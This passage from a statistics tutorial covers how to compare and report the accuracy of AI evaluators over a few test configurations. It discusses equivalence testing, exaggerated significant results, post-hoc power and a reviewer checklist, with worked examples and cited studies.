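The best evaluator in the study, an audio-similarity measure called CLEWS, had a τ of 0.891 with the human ranking, and a Gemini model acting as a judge had 0.870. This means CLEWS agreed with the human ranking on 3 more of the 276 pairs of systems than Gemini did. Wang and colleagues used the same human ranking to choose the best of several versions of CLEWS, which slightly inflates its correlation.

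The 24 systems are not independent either, since they combine eight transcription models with three programs that convert their output into sheet music. The converter has a large effect on the ranking, and systems with different converters are easier to compare. CLEWS ranks 6 of the 192 pairs with different converters (3%) differently from the listeners, and 9 of the 84 pairs with the same converter (11%). A researcher choosing between systems with the same converter should expect the 11% error rate.

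A study that only needs to identify the best item can aim for a high probability of correct selection, which is the chance that the best item ranks first. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, analyse this for judges that score many items in one prompt. They had three LLM judges accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, with a new random order in each batch. One judge accepted 73.0% of proposals that came straight after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came straight after an acceptance. Its 6,000 ratings are therefore not independent, so Li and Ding use the batch as the unit of analysis.

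They prove that, under their model of the judge, averaging each item's ratings over random orders will eventually identify the best item by the judge's own criterion, if that item's lead is large enough relative to these order effects. If a human reader would choose a different item, averaging over more batches will make the wrong choice more likely.

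## Reporting and judging a result from few configurations

Suppose a paper reports that evaluator A was more accurate than evaluator B on 1,600 responses, 84.9% to 79.9%. This result fits the running example, in which B wins two of the eight configurations. It would also fit if A led by 5 points in every configuration, which would be much stronger evidence that A is better in general. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the paper reports each configuration separately.

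### What a report needs to contain

| Item | In the running example | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Every configuration-level difference, with the two counts behind it | +5 (25 and 15), +12 (32 and 8), −2 (18 and 22) and so on | To rerun any test, find outliers and pool studies |
| G and m | 8 and 200 | To check the power |
| What each configuration shares with the others | No shared target model or attack method | To judge whether G is really 8 |
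| The unit that the test resamples or flips | The configuration | To spot pseudoreplication |
| The estimate and its interval | 5.0 points, from −0.7 to 10.7 | To see which differences the data rule out |
| The power assumptions, and when the researchers fixed them | A 5-point difference and a spread of 6 points, fixed before the comparison | To tell a plan from an excuse |
| The population that the claim covers | Configurations of this kind, or these eight alone | To match the claim to the interval |

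The first row is the most useful, because a reader can use the eight differences to recalculate the interval and the p-value. The counts show how noisy each difference is. In configuration 6, A alone was right 22 times and B alone 18 times, which gives a difference of 2 points. Counts of 4 and 0 would give the same difference with far less noise.

A full write-up of the running example could be this short:

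> Evaluators A and B judged the same 1,600 responses, 200 from each of eight configurations that share no target model or attack method. A was more accurate against human labels by an average of 5.0 percentage points (95% interval −0.7 to 10.7; paired t-test on the eight differences, p = 0.076). A led in six configurations and B in two, with differences from −5 to +15 points (all eight are in the table). Before comparing the evaluators, the team chose 5 points as the smallest difference that matters and assumed a between-configuration spread of 6 points, which gave the test 44% power. The results do not establish which evaluator is more accurate on configurations of this kind, or that the two are equally accurate. On these eight configurations alone, the 95% interval for A's average lead is 2.8 to 7.2 points.

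The write-up uses the t-test so that the interval, p-value and power are all based on the same analysis. A team whose main analysis is a sign-flip test should simulate the power of that test instead.

### When the result is not significant

The p-value of 0.076 is easy to misreport as "no difference between A and B". *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Tanboga, 2026) cites a finding that more than half of clinical trials with a non-significant result describe it in the abstract as no difference or no benefit. The guide recommends comparing the confidence interval with the smallest difference that matters, chosen in advance. If the interval includes 0 and contains only differences smaller than that in either direction, the two treatments are practically the same. If the interval rules out a worthwhile benefit but not harm, the trial is negative. An interval that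 includes both 0 and differences large enough to matter usually leaves the question open.

Suppose a difference of 4 points matters in the running example. The interval from −0.7 to 10.7 then leaves open whether A is meaningfully better, but it rules out B being better by 4 points, or even by 1. If B were a new evaluator and A the one already in use, this would be a clear negative result for B, and the team could stop considering the switch.

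Showing that two evaluators are equally accurate takes a different test. No finite study can establish that a difference is exactly 0, so equivalence testing asks whether the difference is smaller than a margin M that the researchers declare beforehand. The usual method is two one-sided tests, often shortened to TOST:

1. Test the hypothesis that B is better by M or more.
2. Test the hypothesis that A is better by M or more.
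3. Declare the evaluators equivalent only if both tests reject at the 5% level.

This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −M and +M. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test has a 5% error rate.

Equivalence is very hard to show with eight configurations. In the running example, the 95% interval extends 5.7 points either side of the estimate, and the 90% interval extends 4.6. Even if the observed difference had been exactly 0, with the same scatter, the 90% interval would have run from −4.6 to 4.6, which is too wide to show equivalence within a 4-point margin.

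If A and B are equally accurate on average, a study of this size would pass the 4-point test about one time in ten, when the eight differences happened to be unusually close together. To have an 80% chance of passing, the study would need a margin of about 8 points, or about 27 configurations if the margin stayed at 4. If A were actually better by 2 points, which is still within the 4-point margin, the study would need more than 70 configurations for the same chance.

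*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined claims of equivalence in another part of AI research. Developers often compress a language model to run on cheaper hardware, then announce that it performs as well as the original. Singh collected 17 such claims from method papers, model descriptions and vendor documentation, and judged 16 eligible. None stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible, and none released the item-by-item results needed to check the claim.

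Two methods can have similar total accuracy but differ on many individual answers. In one of Singh's experiments, two ways of compressing the same model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems. But on 17.7% of the problems, one method was right and the other wrong, with 9.1% favoring one method and 8.5% the other. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.2 to 1.3 points. This does not settle whether the methods are equivalent within 2 points, because an equivalence test would need the 90% interval, and Singh reports no such test for this pair. Singh calculates that, with this much disagreement, the test would need 2,730 problems.

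Singh also analysed 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In the older group, 69% of comparisons showed neither a detectable difference nor equivalence within 2 points. In the newer group the figure was 78%. (A few comparisons showed both, since a large enough sample can detect a difference that is too small to matter.)

In the audit, Singh applied a 2-point margin to every claim and calculated how many items each evaluation needed. Five claims lacked the information for this calculation. Of the other 11, one fell below what Singh calls an approximate planning threshold, because it used 1,838 items and the formula required 2,010. No source reported how often the two models disagreed on individual items, so Singh estimated this from similar comparisons. With a slightly lower estimate, the flagged claim would have passed. Singh therefore does not call any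 of the claims false or conclusively underpowered.

However, the formula requires too few items. It is meant to give 80% power when the true difference is 0, but it accounts for failure on only one side of the margin. With both sides counted, the power is about 60%, and reaching 80% takes 39% more items. The flagged claim would then need about 2,800 items, and some of the ten that passed might also have too few.

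The number of flagged claims also changed during the audit. For a time, Singh used the largest change each source had reported as its margin, which flagged five claims and later four. Singh withdrew that version because a measured result is not a declared tolerance. A researcher comparing evaluators could easily make the same mistake by observing a 3-point gap and then setting the margin from the data, declaring anything under 4 points negligible.

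### When the result is significant

Significant results from small studies tend to overstate the difference. Suppose A's true advantage is 3 points, about the size of JADES's lead over StrongReject in Mu's comparison. With eight configurations and a typical standard error of 2.4 points, an estimate must be about 5.7 points or more to be significant. A correct estimate of 3 points would not be significant. If researchers publish only significant results, nearly all the published estimates will be too high.

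Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose two measures of this problem. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true difference. The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of significant estimates that point the wrong way. Here are both for the running example, with a t-test on eight configurations:

| True advantage of A (points) | Power | Average size of a significant estimate (points) | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign |
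|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5.1 | 5.1 | 15% |
| 3 | 19% | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 44% | 6.8 | 1.4 | under 0.1% |
| 8 | 81% | 8.7 | 1.1 | almost never |

Some of the averages are close to 5.7 points, or even below it, because a study whose differences happen to lie close together has a smaller standard error and can pass with a smaller lead. (Gelman and Carlin's software makes a slightly different assumption about the estimate's distribution, and would give about 3% wrong signs for a true advantage of 3 points.)

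The table agrees with their general finding that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50% and wrong signs become a problem when it is below 10%. For evaluators a few points apart, exaggeration is the more serious worry. A significant result from eight configurations probably has the right sign, but the estimated lead may be twice the true one.

Gelman and Carlin developed the idea while examining a survey of 2,972 people, which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child, a statistically significant result (p = 0.015). Earlier research on what affects the sex of babies had mostly found differences of around 1 point or less, and the survey was far too small to measure a difference of that size reliably. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result would exaggerate it eightfold on average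 and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

The value assumed for the true difference in these calculations has to come from outside the study, since the study's own estimate may be exaggerated. For evaluators, that means using earlier comparisons of similar pairs. Gelman and Carlin recommend trying several plausible values.

Researchers disagree about whether these measures are useful. *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (Lakens, 2025) summarises a preprint by Lakens and colleagues, who call the idea of sign errors incoherent because the probability duplicates error rates that statisticians already use. They accept that selecting significant results inflates estimates, but would rather teach this through the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would be significant. In a reply on the same page, Gelman defends regular use of both measures, though he rarely uses them in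 his own applied work because he seldom selects results by significance.

For a paper with few configurations, the critical effect size is easier to report than the exaggeration ratio because it doesn't require a guess about the true effect. A paper that reports a significant lead of 6 points can help readers by adding that only a lead of about 5.7 points or more could have been significant. Someone planning a follow-up also needs the exaggeration ratio. If the true advantage is 3 points and a published study reports 5.9, a team planning for 5.9 would choose 13 configurations. The follow-up would have about 31% power to detect the true advantage, and the team would probably conclude that the first result had failed to replicate. Detecting 3 points takes about 42 configurations.

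### Power calculated after the result

Authors sometimes calculate a study's power from the observed difference after getting a non-significant result. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) define this observed power as the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis if the observed difference and variability were the true ones. They call the use of such calculations to interpret results "fundamentally flawed".

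For a t-test on a given number of configurations, observed power and the p-value both depend only on the ratio of the difference to its standard error, so each can be calculated from the other. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to observed power of about 50%, and every non-significant result has lower observed power. Explaining a non-significant result by its low observed power therefore only repeats that it was non-significant.

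Judging a null result by its observed power can get the evidence backwards. The running example has a 5-point lead and observed power of 44%. A second study with the same scatter but a lead of only 1 point would have observed power of 7%. If higher observed power made a null result stronger evidence of equality, the study with the 5-point lead would be better evidence that A and B are equal. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016), a blog post that otherwise defends calculating power from observed effects, accepts that for a single test observed power adds nothing to the p-value.

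The power in the model write-up is also 44%, by coincidence, but that figure is legitimate because the team chose 5 points beforehand as the smallest difference that matters. The team would have reported 44% whatever lead it found. Readers can tell the two uses apart only if the report states where the 5 points came from and when the team chose them.

A calculation made after the results are known can still be useful if it doesn't use the observed difference, as Georgantas (2026) shows in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*. Georgantas founded a company whose system scores scientific manuscripts, and compared that system with a one-paragraph prompt to the same language model on 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each was measured by its AUROC, the probability that an accepted paper scores higher than a rejected one. The system reached 0.87 and the prompt 0.80, a difference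 of 0.07 with an interval from −0.01 to 0.16 (p = 0.09).

After seeing these results, Georgantas calculated that 100 papers give 80% power only for a true gap of at least 0.10. The paper marks this as the one power analysis added after unblinding and, in the results section, claims neither superiority nor equivalence. The calculation used the correlation between the two sets of scores and the short prompt's AUROC, but not the difference between the systems. (Georgantas writes that it never used the outcome data. That isn't quite right, because an AUROC cannot be calculated without the acceptance decisions.)

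The paper interprets the result carefully at first, but its discussion and conclusion call the short prompt's performance indistinguishable from the full system's, even though the interval allows for an advantage of up to 0.16. Readers who see only the abstract and conclusion are likely to believe that the two are equivalent, which the study did not test.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, corrected a power figure before collecting any data. To study why AI agents fail at long tasks, they propose restarting an agent from the same saved state with different versions of its history, using 288 saved states from 144 tasks. An earlier draft gave the smallest detectable difference as 4 to 5 percentage points. The published version gives 8 to 10, and they acknowledge that the earlier figure "does not follow from the formula".

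Anyone can check the correction because the paper prints the formula and its inputs. The effective sample size is between 400 and 550 pairs, which gives a standard error of 3.0 to 3.5 points, and multiplying by 2.8 gives 8 to 10 points. The plan also included testing equivalence within 5 points, which would take about 1,500 effective pairs unless pairing reduces the noise. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore describe the design as able to find the direction of the main effects but not to establish equivalence. They revised the figures for their smaller replications even further, from 8–12 points to roughly 20 or more.

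### When no configurations can be added

A team that has run out of models, money or labellers can limit its claim to the eight configurations it tested, treating them as a fixed panel. The 90% interval then extends only about 1.8 points either side of the estimate, so the team could establish equivalence within 4 points on that panel if the observed difference were about 2 points or less. If the team narrows the claim after seeing a disappointing p-value, it should say so and still report the wider interval.

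Another option is to describe the results without testing them. The table of eight differences, the mean and the range describe only the configurations studied, so they require no assumption about others. A descriptive report can still mislead if its title names a winner, because most readers will assume the claim applies to other configurations.

The team can also publish its results in a form that later studies can pool. Three studies like the running example, with 24 different configurations in total, could together detect a difference of about 4 points, compared with 7.8 for one alone. Pooling requires the individual differences and counts, and the exact versions of the evaluators and their instructions. It also requires the names of the target models, so that nobody counts the same configuration twice. Teams need to publish whatever they find, because pooling only significant results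 would exaggerate the difference.

People disagree about whether small, inconclusive studies should be published. Tanboga quotes the statistician Frank Harrell's view that "Underpowered trials are worse than no trials", because people who do not understand power will treat them as evidence. Similarly, if a table shows evaluator A scoring 84.9% and B 79.9%, some readers will probably adopt A, whatever the text says about the interval.

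But if a team withholds its results, the next team would have to pay again to label 1,600 responses, which is expensive. Later teams would also lose eight differences that would help them estimate the between-configuration spread. And if teams publish only when the p-value is below 0.05, the published leads will be too large. Harrell objects mainly to how readers use a result, so it seems better to publish the data with a more modest conclusion. The case for publishing is much weaker when a paper gives only pooled accuracies, because readers then can't judge the uncertainty or combine the results with others.

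### A checklist for reviewers

1. Count the configurations that share no target model or attack method. With fewer than six, a two-sided sign-flip test cannot reach the 5% level.
2. Look for every configuration-level difference, and ask for them if they are missing.
3. Recalculate the standard error as the standard deviation of those differences divided by √G. If the paper's figure is much smaller, the authors probably used responses as the unit.
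4. If the paper claims that two evaluators are equally good, look for a margin declared in advance and a 90% interval that lies inside it.
5. If the paper claims a winner, compare the lead with the smallest lead that could have been significant. When the two are close, the lead is probably exaggerated.
6. Find out where the difference assumed in the power calculation came from and when the authors fixed it. Disregard power calculated from the observed difference.
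7. Check that the title, abstract and conclusion cover the same configurations as the interval.
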